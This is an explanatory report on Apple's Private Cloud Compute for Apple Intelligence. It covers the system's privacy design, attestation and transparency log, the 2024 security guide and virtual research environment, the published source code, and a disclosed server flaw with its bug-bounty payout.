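# Apple's October 2024 Private Cloud Compute Security Guide and Virtual Research Environment

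## What Apple promised in June 2024 and released in October 2024

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI tools that Apple builds into iPhones, iPads and Macs. Models on the device handle the lighter tasks, and the device sends the rest to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers. When Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence on 10 June 2024, its central privacy claim about PCC was that nobody except the user, not even Apple, can access the personal data sent there. On 24 October 2024, Apple published material meant to let outsiders test that claim: a Security Guide to the system, source code for some components, and a Virtual Research Environment (VRE), which runs the PCC server software in a virtual machine on a Mac.

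Fairly ordinary tasks go to the servers. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, checked which features of macOS 15.4 relied on PCC. Proofreading and rewriting ran on the Mac, while summarising a text, turning it into a list or table, and drafting a smart reply to an email used the cloud. The operating system chooses between the two without notifying the user, and the researchers found no setting that restricts Apple Intelligence to local models.

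### Why a cloud model has to read the request

Apple can deliver iMessages without being able to read them because they are end-to-end encrypted, but a language model has to compute on the words themselves. Homomorphic encryption in principle allows computation on data that stays encrypted. According to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), the security firm's review of Apple's announcement, it was still too slow for such models at cloud scale. The server therefore has to decrypt the request, and the user normally has to take the operator's word for what happens to it afterward.

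*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's technical post on the new system, describes the problems with that arrangement. If a provider says it does not log user data, researchers generally have no way to check, and a later version of the software could start logging sensitive data without anyone outside noticing. A load balancer, the machine that spreads traffic across servers, might record thousands of requests while engineers track down a fault. Publishing the source code would not solve this problem, because a user's phone usually cannot confirm that the server is running the published version. During an outage, administrators often log in with broad privileges. They could accidentally copy user data while making a backup, and criminals try to steal their credentials to gain this access.

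Encryption alone cannot solve this. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, a server that has decrypted a request could always keep a copy, and no cryptographic protocol can force it to delete one. Deletion depends on the server's software, so whether users can rely on PCC depends on whether someone other than Apple can find out what software the servers run and what it does.

### The path of one request

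A PCC node is the machine that decrypts and answers a request. The original nodes are servers that Apple built around its own chips, with two security features from the iPhone: the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds cryptographic keys, and Secure Boot, which lets only authorised software start. The nodes run a cut-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS. A node can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular node. Once the Secure Enclave has loaded the list, nobody can change it while the node is running.

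Before its first request, the user's device has to show that it is entitled to use the service, without letting the nodes identify its owner. According to Dittmar and colleagues, the device first authorises itself to an identity service, which issues a long-lived token. It then exchanges that token for a batch of one-time tokens at a second service. Both kinds of token rely on blind signatures, in which the signer approves a token without seeing its final form and so cannot later link it to the person who received it. The second service can still limit how many tokens a device gets and block devices that abuse the system.

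When the user asks for, say, a summary, these steps follow:

1. The device asks PCC's load balancer for nodes, and the load balancer returns a small group that are likely to be free.
2. The device checks each node's certificate and its attestation, a signed statement of the hardware and software the node is running. It accepts only nodes whose software matches an entry in a public log of PCC releases.
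3. The device encrypts the request so that only the accepted nodes can open it. The request contains the prompt, the choice of model and some settings.
4. The encrypted request travels through a relay that another company operates. The relay receives the device's internet address but cannot decrypt the contents. Apple's servers receive the contents without the address.
5. A gateway checks the one-time token. The node then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token inside it, runs the model and returns the answer.
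6. The node deletes the data associated with the request.

Load balancers and gateways lie outside what Apple calls the trust boundary, meaning they handle the traffic but have no keys to decrypt it. The anonymity has limits. Dittmar and colleagues note that the separation holds only as long as Apple and the relay operator do not share address information. A prompt may also contain the user's name or a whole email thread, all of which the node must read to respond.

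### Apple's five requirements

Apple designed PCC around five requirements. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says it kept them unchanged when it extended the system to Google's data centres in June 2026.

*Stateless computation* means that PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, including in logs or for debugging. Only the user may have access to the data, even while the node is processing it. The node deletes the data and periodically recycles the areas of memory that handled it, in case any remains. The Secure Enclave also picks new random keys for the data volume at every restart, which makes anything previously written there unreadable. Trail of Bits observed that these protections can hold only while Apple uses PCC to run models rather than train them, because a model trained on user data retains traces of it in its weights. The firm wanted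 to know whether Apple would ever train models on PCC. In June, Apple committed to using requests only for the operation the user asked for, which rules out training on them, so the remaining concern is whether Apple will keep that policy.

*Enforceable guarantees* are protections that technology enforces, rather than rules that staff are supposed to follow. It must be possible to constrain and analyse every component they depend on. Apple therefore gives the load balancer no keys, so that nobody has to consider what an engineer might do with it while troubleshooting.

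*No privileged runtime access* means that Apple's own engineers cannot bypass the protections, even in a serious outage, or load software onto a running node that would let them do so. Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that it has specified in advance can leave the node. Trail of Bits took this as a sign that Apple would give up some ability to monitor the system, and perhaps some reliability, in exchange for privacy. It added that outsiders could not fully analyse the arrangement unless Apple disclosed which fields the logs contain.

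*Non-targetability* means that an attacker cannot target particular users without attacking PCC as a whole, which Apple expects to be expensive and easy to notice. In a conventional service, each application server may hold credentials for the entire user database, so breaking into one server could expose every user. A PCC node can decrypt only the small share of requests that devices have encrypted for it, and the load balancer has no information about whose requests it is routing. To guard against physical attacks, Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the case, checks the machines again when they reach the data centre, and has a third-party observer monitor that process.

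Apple also says that outsiders can statistically audit the load balancer's choices to catch an attacker who controls both the load balancer and a compromised node. Trail of Bits doubted this because an attacker with that much control could presumably fake the statistics unless the auditors took their measurements from the network itself.

*Verifiable transparency* requires that researchers be able to check Apple's privacy claims against the software and confirm that the same software is running in production. The second requirement is more unusual for a cloud service, though Apple acknowledged that specialised mechanisms for it already existed, such as Intel's SGX and Amazon's Nitro attestation. Trail of Bits saw a lasting weakness in how Apple meets this requirement, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind the attestations, so the attestations can offer users only limited guarantees.

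### What Apple promised researchers

A press release from Apple (2024) that June gave the promise in its shortest form. Craig Federighi, who runs the company's software engineering, said that Apple had designed the system "so that independent experts can verify these protections." The commitments in Apple's technical post were more specific:

- Apple would publish the measurements of all code running on PCC in a transparency log. A measurement is a cryptographic hash that identifies an exact piece of software, and the log is append-only, so nobody can remove an entry without detection.
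- It would publish the software itself, in binary form, for every production build. The deadline was 90 days after a build entered the log, or the arrival of a relevant software update if that came sooner.
- It would release and maintain official research tools, including the VRE.
- It would "periodically" publish some of the security-critical source code.
- PCC images would include two pieces of firmware in unencrypted form, a first for any Apple platform: iBoot, which starts the machine, and sepOS, the operating system of the Secure Enclave.
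- It would pay bounties for important findings, with especially large sums for flaws that undermined its privacy claims.

Apple promised to release the binaries for every production build, but only a subset of the source code. Binaries are what the processor executes, and working out what they do without the source takes slow reverse engineering. Trail of Bits called Apple's design excellent on conventional security, but it had no access to the code when it published its review on 14 June 2024. It warned that how much reviewers could check would depend on what Apple chose to release, and described the company as "notoriously secretive."

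### The early access

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the post that accompanied the October release, says that in the weeks after the June announcement the company gave "third-party auditors and select security researchers early access" to the resources it had created for inspecting PCC. Those resources included the VRE.

Apple did not name the auditors or researchers, or say how many there were, how it chose them or what terms they accepted. The VRE is the only resource it identified, so it is unclear whether they also received source code or a draft of the Security Guide. Apple did not say which versions of the software they examined, and it reported no findings. As of December 2026, no participant appears to have come forward, and no report from the early access seems to be public. Confidentiality terms might be the reason, but that is a guess.

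Nothing public seems to connect the auditors who had early access with Ernst & Young. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) does include that firm's examination of the system for preparing PCC servers, covering a period that begins in the same summer, on 31 July 2024. But an accountant's examination of internal controls is a different job from testing software in a virtual machine.

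The early access is therefore very weak evidence for Apple's privacy claims. It suggests Apple had working research tools some months before launch and was willing to show them to outsiders it chose. Nobody else can tell how thoroughly those outsiders looked or whether they found anything.

### What Apple opened to everyone

The public release came on 24 October 2024, the week before Apple Intelligence launched, as 9to5Mac reported. It had four parts, and Apple addressed it to all security and privacy researchers and anyone else "with interest and a technical curiosity."

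The Security Guide explains PCC's components and how they work together. It covers attestation, request routing, and how the system should withstand various kinds of attack. In June, Apple had promised only a technical "deep dive" to follow the beta.

The VRE came with the developer preview of macOS Sequoia 15.1 and required a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Its tools can list the PCC software releases, check the log for consistency, and download each release's binaries. They can also start a release in a virtual machine, run demonstration models on it, and modify or debug the software.

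Apple also published source code, under a limited-use licence. Apple highlighted four projects:

- CloudAttestation, which builds and checks the nodes' attestations.
- Thimble, which includes the program on the user's device that refuses to send data to unverified nodes.
- splunkloggingd, which filters the logs that may leave a node.
- srd_tools, which contains the code of the VRE tools.

The third of these partly answers Trail of Bits' question about the logs. Apple published the code on the same day in a public repository, *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), and was still updating it in April 2025.

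The last part was an extension of Apple's existing bug bounty programme to PCC, with rewards comparable to those for iOS.

Set against the June commitments, the release looks like this:

| Promised in June 2024 | Released in October 2024 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Public log of measurements | Log available, with tools to check its consistency | Yes |
| Binaries of every production build, within 90 days at most | Tools to download the binaries for each release | Yes at launch; the deadline applies to every later build |
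| Official research tools, including the VRE | VRE in a developer preview of macOS | Yes |
| Some security-critical source code, periodically | Code for selected components, under a limited-use licence | Yes |
| Unencrypted iBoot and sepOS firmware | No mention in the announcement | Unclear |
| Bounties for PCC research | New PCC categories in Apple's bounty programme | Yes |

Only the firmware row is in real doubt. In its October announcement, Apple said a virtual Secure Enclave processor would open that component to security research for the first time. But researchers could run the virtual processor without being able to read its operating system, and Apple did not say in the announcement whether it had supplied the operating system in readable form. Apple may still have kept its promise, since the firmware could have shipped inside the images without a mention.

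Two of the promises also have no end date. Apple must publish every new build for as long as it runs PCC, and it promised to publish source code "periodically" without setting a schedule. A researcher in October 2024 could therefore judge only the first releases.

### How this differs from Apple's iPhone research programme

Apple presented the October release as building on its experience with the Apple Security Research Device Program, which lends researchers a specially prepared iPhone. The phone gives them shell access and lets them run their own tools and customise the kernel, the core of the operating system. Applicants need a proven record of finding security flaws, must live in an eligible country or region, and cannot have worked for Apple in the previous 12 months. Apple lends a limited number of phones each year, for renewable 12-month terms, and the phones must stay on the participants'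 premises. Anyone who uses one to find a vulnerability must report it promptly. For the 2024 round, Apple also offered phones to selected university teachers. The 2026 application period closed on 30 October.

Apple does not select who can use the VRE. A student with a suitable Mac can run the same server software as a professional without Apple's approval, which makes it harder for the company to influence who examines PCC. The early access of summer 2024 was closer to the iPhone programme, but lacked that programme's published entry criteria.

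The iPhone programme, by contrast, provides a real device. Dittmar and colleagues used one of its phones, an iPhone 16, to confirm how the user's side of PCC works. The VRE only simulates a node, and the October release gave the people who downloaded it no access to the servers in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's cloud. In its post on the expansion, it promised researchers access to live nodes there in a special research mode, through the bounty programme, with details to follow later that year.

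## What the guide, source code and transparency log let outsiders check

Researchers had no access to Apple's data centres in October 2024, so they had to start from what Apple published. The Security Guide is the best place to begin. It covers PCC's core requirements, then the hardware root of trust (the security features that Apple fixes in the server's hardware), the operating system, request handling, the publication of software releases and server management. A separate chapter covers how well the system would withstand attacks. Apple matched its bounty categories to the most critical threats in the guide: accidental leaks through configuration mistakes, break-ins through malicious requests, and attackers with physical or internal access.

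Ten appendices to the guide set out technical details such as the format of the secure-boot manifest, the contents of an attestation and the protocol for communicating with the transparency log. A researcher who distrusts Apple's tools could in principle use these details to write independent ones.

ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, shows that Apple revised the guide on 7 July and 14 August 2026. In July, Apple moved the full list of topics onto the guide's front page, so the change does not show when Apple wrote each chapter. The list ConductAtlas captured goes well beyond summarising emails. It includes image generation, speech synthesis, descriptions of home security video, and a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps "bounded cross-request state" over an open connection. But Apple's first requirement is that a node keep nothing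 once it has answered. The agent's limited memory within one conversation may be compatible with that requirement, but a reviewer would need to check where the limit lies.

### Two protections on a running node

The guide describes an Ephemeral Data Mode, which gives a node new random storage keys at every restart. On a phone, this would make the owner lose their photos, but a PCC node has no such data to preserve. The mode protects against someone who steals a disk or restarts a node to look for leftover data. It has no effect between restarts, so if a node ran for a month, only its ordinary software would prevent a copy of a user's request from staying on the disk all that time.

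Restricted Execution Mode limits which programs can run once user data arrives. Some programs are needed only to set up a node and could later help an intruder, so the node blocks them before it accepts requests. The Trusted Execution Monitor, a small piece of system software separate from the kernel, enforces the restriction. *Modern iOS Security Features* (2025), a study of Apple's recent defences, found that this monitor enforces code signing and entitlements, the permissions that Apple grants to individual programs. The study left a detailed analysis of the monitor to future work.

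Restricted Execution Mode controls which programs may run, but an approved program can still misbehave. If a malicious prompt exploited a bug in the program that runs the model, the attacker would be operating inside allowed software. PCC relies on other defences against such attacks, such as memory-safe code and separate address spaces.

### One release, from build to encrypted request

Apple issued PCC release 5E290.3 to fix a flaw, which makes it a good example. An attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information from earlier releases, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The route from Apple's build system to a user's encrypted request has five steps.

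1. Apple builds the release and computes its measurement. Each node starts from its own signed secure-boot ticket, which lists the software it may load. The guide explains how to convert a ticket into a standard form, so that different nodes running the same release produce the same measurement. Outsiders cannot watch the build. They have to trust Apple about which source code went into it.

2. Apple adds the measurement to the transparency log. Anyone can see the entry and, with Apple's research tools, check that the log is consistent. Once Apple publishes the binaries, a researcher can hash them and confirm that they match the entry. Until then the entry only shows that some release exists.

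3. A node boots the release and attests to it. Its Secure Enclave vouches for the measurement and for the public key that devices will use to reach the node. Researchers can study the format and check the signatures. They cannot confirm for themselves that the signing key sits inside a genuine, untampered PCC server, because Apple runs the process that certifies each node. Apple has had Ernst & Young examine its controls over that process, most recently for the year to 30 April 2026.

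4. The user's device compares the attested measurement with the log and refuses the node if it finds no match. Researchers can examine the client software on devices in their own hands, as Dittmar and colleagues did. Apple also writes the device's software and could weaken the check in an update, but that update would have to run on the user's own device, where researchers have a better chance of finding it than in a data centre.

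5. The device encrypts the request with a payload key, then encrypts that key to the public keys of the nodes it has accepted. A node running unlisted software receives no usable key. Researchers can read the code for this step. They have to trust the hardware to keep the node's private key from being copied, and the release to handle the decrypted request as Apple describes.

All five steps could have worked perfectly for the releases before 5E290.3, and each flawed release could have had a valid log entry and an accurate attestation. Attestation lets a device identify the software, but people still have to find the bugs in it. Apple disclosed this bug in the guide's release notes, under darwin-init, the program that configures a node as it starts.

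### Why a removed log entry leaves a trace

Apple compares its log to the one behind iMessage Contact Key Verification, which helps users confirm whom they are messaging. Logs of this type usually rely on a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With four releases, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

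root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Suppose Apple later wanted to remove the second release. Without h₂, the value H(h₁ ‖ h₂) changes, and so does the root. Anyone who had saved the old root could ask for proof that the current log extends the old one. Apple could not produce that proof without breaking the hash function.

The same structure lets a phone check one entry without downloading the whole log. To prove that the third release is present, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The phone hashes the third release's entry, combines the result with those two values and checks whether the final hash matches the published root. For a log of 1,000 entries, the proof requires about ten hashes.

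The operator could still keep two logs. *Contour* (2017), a proposal for logging software releases, calls this a split-view attack. Apple could, for example, show one user's phone a log that included a malicious release and show researchers a log without it. Each log would pass its own consistency checks, and the user and researchers would discover the difference only by comparing the logs' roots.

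One defence is to have independent witnesses sign each new root after checking that it extends the previous one. Devices would then reject any root without enough signatures, so Apple would need the witnesses' cooperation to maintain a second log. Another defence is to have someone else run the log. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a design for processing data from users' devices on protected servers, in which the service provider publishes to Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit.

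Apple does not appear to use independent witnesses for its transparency log. In a Hacker News discussion of Apple's October 2024 announcement, one commenter welcomed the release but hoped Apple would add "witness cosignatures" to the log. There seems to be no public sign that Apple has done so. It might have made other arrangements without announcing them, but for now users should probably assume that only Apple vouches for the log.

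Users have a partial substitute in the Apple Intelligence Report that their devices can produce, which contains transparency data about the PCC nodes they used. Someone who compared that data with the public log could notice a release that researchers had never seen. I expect very few people to do this, so a split view aimed at a handful of users could easily go unnoticed.

### What the source code reveals

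The public repository is small, at about 1.5 megabytes in April 2025, and mostly written in Swift, according to Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the code, *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)*. Apple says there that it publishes the code only for security research and verification.

Of the four projects Apple highlighted, CloudAttestation and Thimble matter most for the chain above. CloudAttestation's source shows what a device requires before it accepts a node. Thimble's source shows how the device's client program, privatecloudcomputed, enforces those requirements, and describes how other programs communicate with it. Dittmar and colleagues used that description to send their own prompts to PCC. Their success is decent evidence that this part of the published code matches what Apple ships.

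Researchers can check the source code of splunkloggingd, the log filter, for mistakes that would let personal data through. To learn what the node's other software tries to log, they have to examine those components, many of which are available only as binaries. The source code of the VRE tools, srd_tools, helps researchers work out where the virtual machine differs from a real node.

Besides these four projects, the repository includes parts of CloudBoard, which handles requests on the node. The published code is still far from the complete operating system and model software.

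Researchers face four practical limits:

- Apple's licence restricts what they may do with the source, and reportedly lasts only 90 days. That is short for serious research: the benchmarks that Dittmar and colleagues ran on the live model took about three months by themselves.
- Apple provides no reproducible builds. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same binary as the developer. Without one, a researcher who finds the source satisfactory still has to establish that the binary does the same thing.
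- The binaries that Dittmar and colleagues studied had no symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables. Analysts have to work out the purpose of each piece of code from its behaviour.
- Because Apple may publish a release's binaries up to 90 days after logging it, users could for a time be sending data to software that no outsider has inspected.

Dittmar and colleagues found that the published source code checks a signature on access tokens, but the live service skipped that check. When they reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

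Even with the delay in publication, the log strongly deters a company that expects to stay in business from shipping a malicious release. If Apple logged one, it would have to publish the incriminating binaries within 90 days or visibly break its promise to do so. Publication would still come too late for anyone whose data the release had already exposed.

### How Trail of Bits' objections stand

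Trail of Bits reviewed the design before any of this material was available. Besides its concerns about keys, logs and training, the firm worried about Apple's graphics processors. Earlier in 2024 it had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let an attacker on the same machine read a language model's output. Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable that June. The firm thought PCC's non-targetability might reduce the risk, since an attacker would have difficulty getting onto the same node as a chosen victim.

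| Objection in June 2024 | What Apple has since released | Does it answer the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple might release too little code to review | Tools to download the binaries of each release, and source for selected components | Mostly |
| Review might require extensive reverse engineering | The guide and partial source | Only for the parts they cover |
| Outsiders need to know what the logs contain | Source code of the log filter | Partly |
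| Apple controls the attestation keys | Detailed documentation of attestation | No |
| Apple's graphics chips might leak data | Software that researchers can inspect | No, because a hardware flaw may not show in the software |
| Apple might train models on PCC | Binaries that researchers can search for training code | Only for releases that someone has reviewed |

Apple's release best addressed the objections about secrecy, which more disclosure can fix. The problem with the attestation keys comes from the design. When Apple expanded PCC to Google's data centres in 2026, it rooted the attestation of sensitive components in hardware from at least two independent vendors, but it kept sole control over which PCC software its devices trust.

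### Can PCC prove that it does not learn from a photo?

The question about training came up again in 2026 because of Apple Reference Image, a feature Apple introduced that September. It is meant to show that a photo came from an iPhone's camera sensor. The phone sends the complete raw image to PCC, where software checks the sensor's signature and develops the image into a JPEG. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, asked whether PCC makes it technically impossible for that software to learn from the photo or keep information about it.

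Their answer is that attestation and the log cannot establish this by themselves. Call a server program B, its measurement m(B) and the log L. A device accepts B if

the attestation of m(B) is valid, and m(B) ∈ L.

Neither condition concerns what B does with the image. Suppose B₀ only develops photos, while B₁ returns the same JPEG and also trains a model on it. If Apple logs both, a device will accept either. Computer scientists have known about this limit since at least 2004, when Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued that attestation certifies which program is running and leaves people to infer how it behaves.

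Husain and Nguyen built the two programs and ran them on 27 public-domain photos. They used ordinary containers on one machine, with a simulated attestation key and log. Both programs passed the client's checks and returned identical JPEGs. When the researchers removed B₁ from the log, the client rejected B₁, so the checks were working.

For each photo, B₁ also saved part of a gradient, the set of adjustments that a training step would make to a model. In a fully connected layer processing one image x, the gradient for a neuron's weights equals the gradient for its bias multiplied by x. Anyone holding both can therefore recover the image by division:

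x = (weight gradient) / (bias gradient)

provided the bias gradient is not zero. The recovered images matched the program's 64 × 64 pixel inputs almost exactly, with a maximum error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel. Each saved gradient took up about 48 kilobytes. Depending on the run, B₁'s median response was between 0 and 2.1 milliseconds slower than B₀'s.

This recovery works only under narrow conditions. B₁ processed one photo at a time through a type of layer that is easy to invert, and it recovered a shrunken copy of the photo. Husain and Nguyen present the result as proof that an authorised program can keep a disguised copy, but they do not claim that Apple does so.

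I think their logical point is right, but the experiment makes hidden learning look easier than it would be on PCC. B₁ wrote its gradients to a local disk. On a real node, Ephemeral Data Mode would make them unreadable at the next restart, so the program would need a way to send them off the node. Apple would also have to put B₁ in the public log and publish its binaries, where a researcher might find the training code. A careful review could provide strong evidence that a particular release does not learn from photos, even though attestation cannot.

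Husain and Nguyen point out that such a review has to cover model weights, configuration and data packages as well as ordinary code, since all of them can affect what a node does. They recommend that Apple bar the photo software from computing or keeping gradients, give it only temporary memory, and disable its outbound connections unless the feature needs them and independent auditors have checked them. According to Apple's privacy notice for the feature, PCC sends sensor identifiers and selected photo metadata to Apple, so reviewers would need to establish exactly what those messages can contain.

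## What running the server software on a Mac can test

Source code can suggest that a PCC node deletes each request, but a researcher has to watch the software run to see whether it does. The VRE lets researchers do this without access to Apple's servers by running the same software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Dittmar and colleagues describe its use as dynamic analysis, meaning the study of software while it handles a request.

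### From a log entry to a working node

The first version of the VRE needed an Apple silicon Mac with a preview of macOS Sequoia 15.1, but the underlying technology also works on later versions of macOS and on an ordinary laptop. pengcff's *vphone-cli*, which reuses Apple's research virtual machines, lists successful tests on a MacBook Air running macOS 26.3. The owner first had to restart the Mac in recovery mode and allow "research guests." PCC has taken on heavier work since 2024, including image generation, so recent releases may need more memory than the original 16-gigabyte minimum to run well.

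A session with Apple's tools goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher lists the releases in the transparency log, checks that the log is consistent and chooses a release.
2. The tools download the binaries for that release.
3. The Mac boots the release in a virtual machine. As on a real server, the node loads its system software and services from signed bundles, which Apple calls cryptexes.
4. The researcher sends a prompt to a demonstration model. The virtual node processes it and returns an answer, and the researcher can observe both ends of the exchange.
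5. The researcher can attach a debugger, pause a program, inspect its memory or change its code, then send the prompt again. A user's phone should refuse to trust a node that runs a modified program.

The 2026 Security Guide, whose contents list ConductAtlas captured, covers two more specialised tools. One is a "research variant" of the software for deeper study. A researcher who finds a flaw in that variant still has to check whether the flaw also exists in the version that serves users. The other, Shadow Tunneling, replaces some of the node's applications with stand-ins that the researcher controls. A researcher could use it to make one component return a malformed reply and see how the others handle it.

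### Where the virtual node differs from a server

Apple describes its changes to the node software as minor. The differences still determine which results carry over to production:

| Part | Production node | VRE |
|---|---|---|
| Userspace software | Apple's release | Runs identically |
| Kernel and boot process | Built for Apple's servers | Adapted for a virtual machine |
| Secure Enclave | A separate physical processor | A virtual processor |
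| Graphics | The server's own hardware | The Mac's hardware, reached through macOS |
| Models | Apple's production models | Demonstration models |
| Surroundings | Load balancers, gateways, a relay and other nodes | No data centre |

Userspace means every program outside the kernel. It includes most of the code that matters for privacy, such as the programs that handle requests, run the model and filter the logs. If one of these mishandles data in the VRE, it probably does the same on a server.

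The Secure Enclave is normally very hard to study because Apple isolates it from the rest of the machine. With a virtual one, researchers can test the logic of its software, for example whether it ever releases a key when it should not. Testing whether the physical chip would resist someone with laboratory equipment still requires the chip itself. A phone should not accept a virtual node as a genuine server, since Apple certifies only its own machines.

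Language models need a graphics processor to respond at a reasonable speed, and imitating one in software would be very slow. The VRE instead uses paravirtualized graphics, in which a guest system adapted to run in a virtual machine passes its graphics commands to macOS, which runs them on the Mac's own chip. This makes it practical to run a model in the VRE, but the test then uses different graphics hardware and drivers from those in the data centre. A leak of data from graphics memory like LeftoverLocals, which Trail of Bits worried about in 2024, could exist on Apple's servers without appearing in the VRE.

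### Which privacy claims a researcher can test

Stateless computation is the most natural requirement to test. A researcher could put an invented word in a prompt, wait for the answer, and then search the virtual node's disk and outgoing logs for that word. Finding it there would be strong evidence of a flaw. A match in memory would be harder to interpret, because a node recycles some memory only periodically.

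A clean search is weaker evidence. If a proportion p of requests leaves a trace, the chance of n clean searches in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 3,000 clean searches, a researcher could be fairly confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 leaves a trace. In a service handling a million requests a day, that would still allow almost 1,000 traces a day. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. A fault that appears only with an unusually long email, or when two requests arrive at the same moment, could escape all 3,000 tests. Reading the code is a better way to find rare faults like these, so the two methods work best together.

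The VRE is also well suited to testing whether a malicious request can take over a node. Researchers can send millions of malformed inputs without harming anyone and examine every crash to see whether an attacker could exploit it. They can also look for remote shells and try to load new programs after startup, which helps test Apple's promise that its engineers have no privileged access to a running node.

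Much of non-targetability depends on how the load balancer picks nodes, whether the relay operator keeps addresses private, and whether anyone has tampered with a server on its way to the data centre. A single virtual node provides almost no information about any of these. It is also less relevant to newer features, because the 2026 guide describes an agent that coordinates work across several nodes, and nodes that check each other's attestations on the user's behalf. Shadow Tunneling might let researchers simulate some of those interactions, but the simulation would reflect only their assumptions about how the other components behave.

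Apple can change some of a node's settings and supply it with data files while it runs. Researchers can test the settings they know about, but a successful test does not establish that every production node uses those settings.

Software can often detect that it is running in a virtual machine, so a dishonest operator could write a program that deleted prompts there but kept them on real servers. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly cut their emissions only during official tests. But Apple would have to publish such a program with the rest of the release, and someone reading the binaries might notice code that checked for a virtual machine and then treated user data differently.

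The Mac-based VRE cannot reproduce the hardware of the newest part of PCC, the nodes in Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple has promised public research tools for these nodes.

### The flaw that Drinor Selmanaj found

The main published result from the VRE is CVE-2026-20685, the flaw that Apple fixed in release 5E290.3. Drinor Selmanaj discovered it. He is the founder and chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Sentry (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). Sentry published his account, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, on 31 July 2026.

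The flaw was in darwin-init, the first userspace program that a node starts. It runs as root, with full administrative rights. It fetches the node's configuration, downloads and installs the cryptexes, then restarts userspace to start the services that handle requests.

Selmanaj found a path traversal bug in darwin-init. An archive contains a name and location for each file inside it, and a program that unpacks the archive should check that every location is within one folder. Otherwise, a malicious archive can place a file somewhere else. Because darwin-init ran as root and skipped this check for some archives, an attacker who supplied one could write files to parts of the system that should have been off limits.

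Two safeguards might have prevented this. Apple's published source included a function to validate each cryptex's configuration, but the function was empty and rejected nothing. A checksum could have exposed a substituted archive, but darwin-init didn't require one.

Anyone reading Apple's public code could have noticed the empty function, but it would have been hard to tell from the source alone whether it mattered. Another component might have done the checking, or the shipped program might have differed from the published code. The VRE let Selmanaj test the whole startup process. He wrote files as root and redirected the node's telemetry, including data about model requests, to a server he controlled.

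Telemetry consists of measurements and log messages about a system's work, which can reveal sensitive facts about requests without containing their text. Some press coverage was less precise. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) described the diverted material as data linked to the AI requests the server processed, which a reader could easily take to mean users' prompts. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* was closer to Selmanaj's wording and referred to sensitive inference telemetry.

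The attack also shows the limits of several protections in the Security Guide. Ephemeral Data Mode changes the storage keys when a node restarts, but darwin-init restarts only userspace, and Sentry found that the files it had written remained after this restart. Restricted Execution Mode blocks unapproved programs, but an attacker who changes where an approved program sends its output may not need any others. Attestation identifies the software Apple released, which does not include a file added to the data volume. An altered server might therefore have passed a phone's checks, though an experiment in a virtual machine cannot establish this.

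### Would the attack have worked on Apple's servers?

An ordinary PCC user could not have carried out Selmanaj's attack. According to MITRE's record, the attacker needed a privileged network position, meaning control over part of the network that lets them intercept or change traffic. The attack also relied on supplying the configuration a node used at startup. The most likely attackers would be an Apple insider or someone who had already broken into the company's internal network.

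This makes the flaw much less dangerous than one that anybody could exploit from a phone. But PCC's central promise is that even Apple cannot read what users send, so the system should withstand an attack that requires an insider's access.

A researcher using the VRE already has that access, because they own the Mac, control the virtual machine's network and choose its configuration. Selmanaj's experiment therefore showed what the software would do once an attacker had supplied a malicious configuration, but not how hard it would be to supply one in a data centre. Apple may have had other defences there, such as restrictions on which machines could send a node its settings. There is no public sign that anyone used the flaw against a production server or obtained a real user's data.

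Apple's response suggests that it took the risk to production seriously. It listed the affected product as its PCC server software and released a fix. Its bounty rules also require a bug to be exploitable and to pose a potential real-world threat to users. This is decent evidence that the problem was not limited to the virtual machine, although Apple has not published the analysis behind its decision.

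Apple published the CVE record on 18 May 2026, more than ten weeks before Selmanaj's account. Researchers can compare the binaries of 5E290.3 with those of an earlier release to see how Apple fixed the bug, and test the fix in the VRE. The record lists all earlier releases as affected, but the flaw may not have been present in all of them, because companies often list every earlier release when they have not worked out which version introduced a bug. If the flaw did date from the first release, everyone who examined PCC in its first year either missed it or did not disclose it.

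### What Apple pays for PCC flaws

Apple set these maximum rewards in October 2024:

| Attacker's starting point | What the attacker achieves | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Runs arbitrary code with arbitrary entitlements | $1,000,000 |
| Remote | Gets hold of users' requests, or sensitive details about them, beyond the trust boundary | $250,000 |
| Privileged network position | Gets hold of a user's requests, or other sensitive facts about that person, beyond the trust boundary | $150,000 |
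| Privileged network position | Runs unattested code | $100,000 |
| None specified | Finds data that Apple exposed by accident through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

Selmanaj's $150,000 payment equals the maximum in the third row, so Apple seems to have accepted that sensitive information could cross the trust boundary. But that category also covers sensitive information other than request data, so the payment does not show that prompts leaked.

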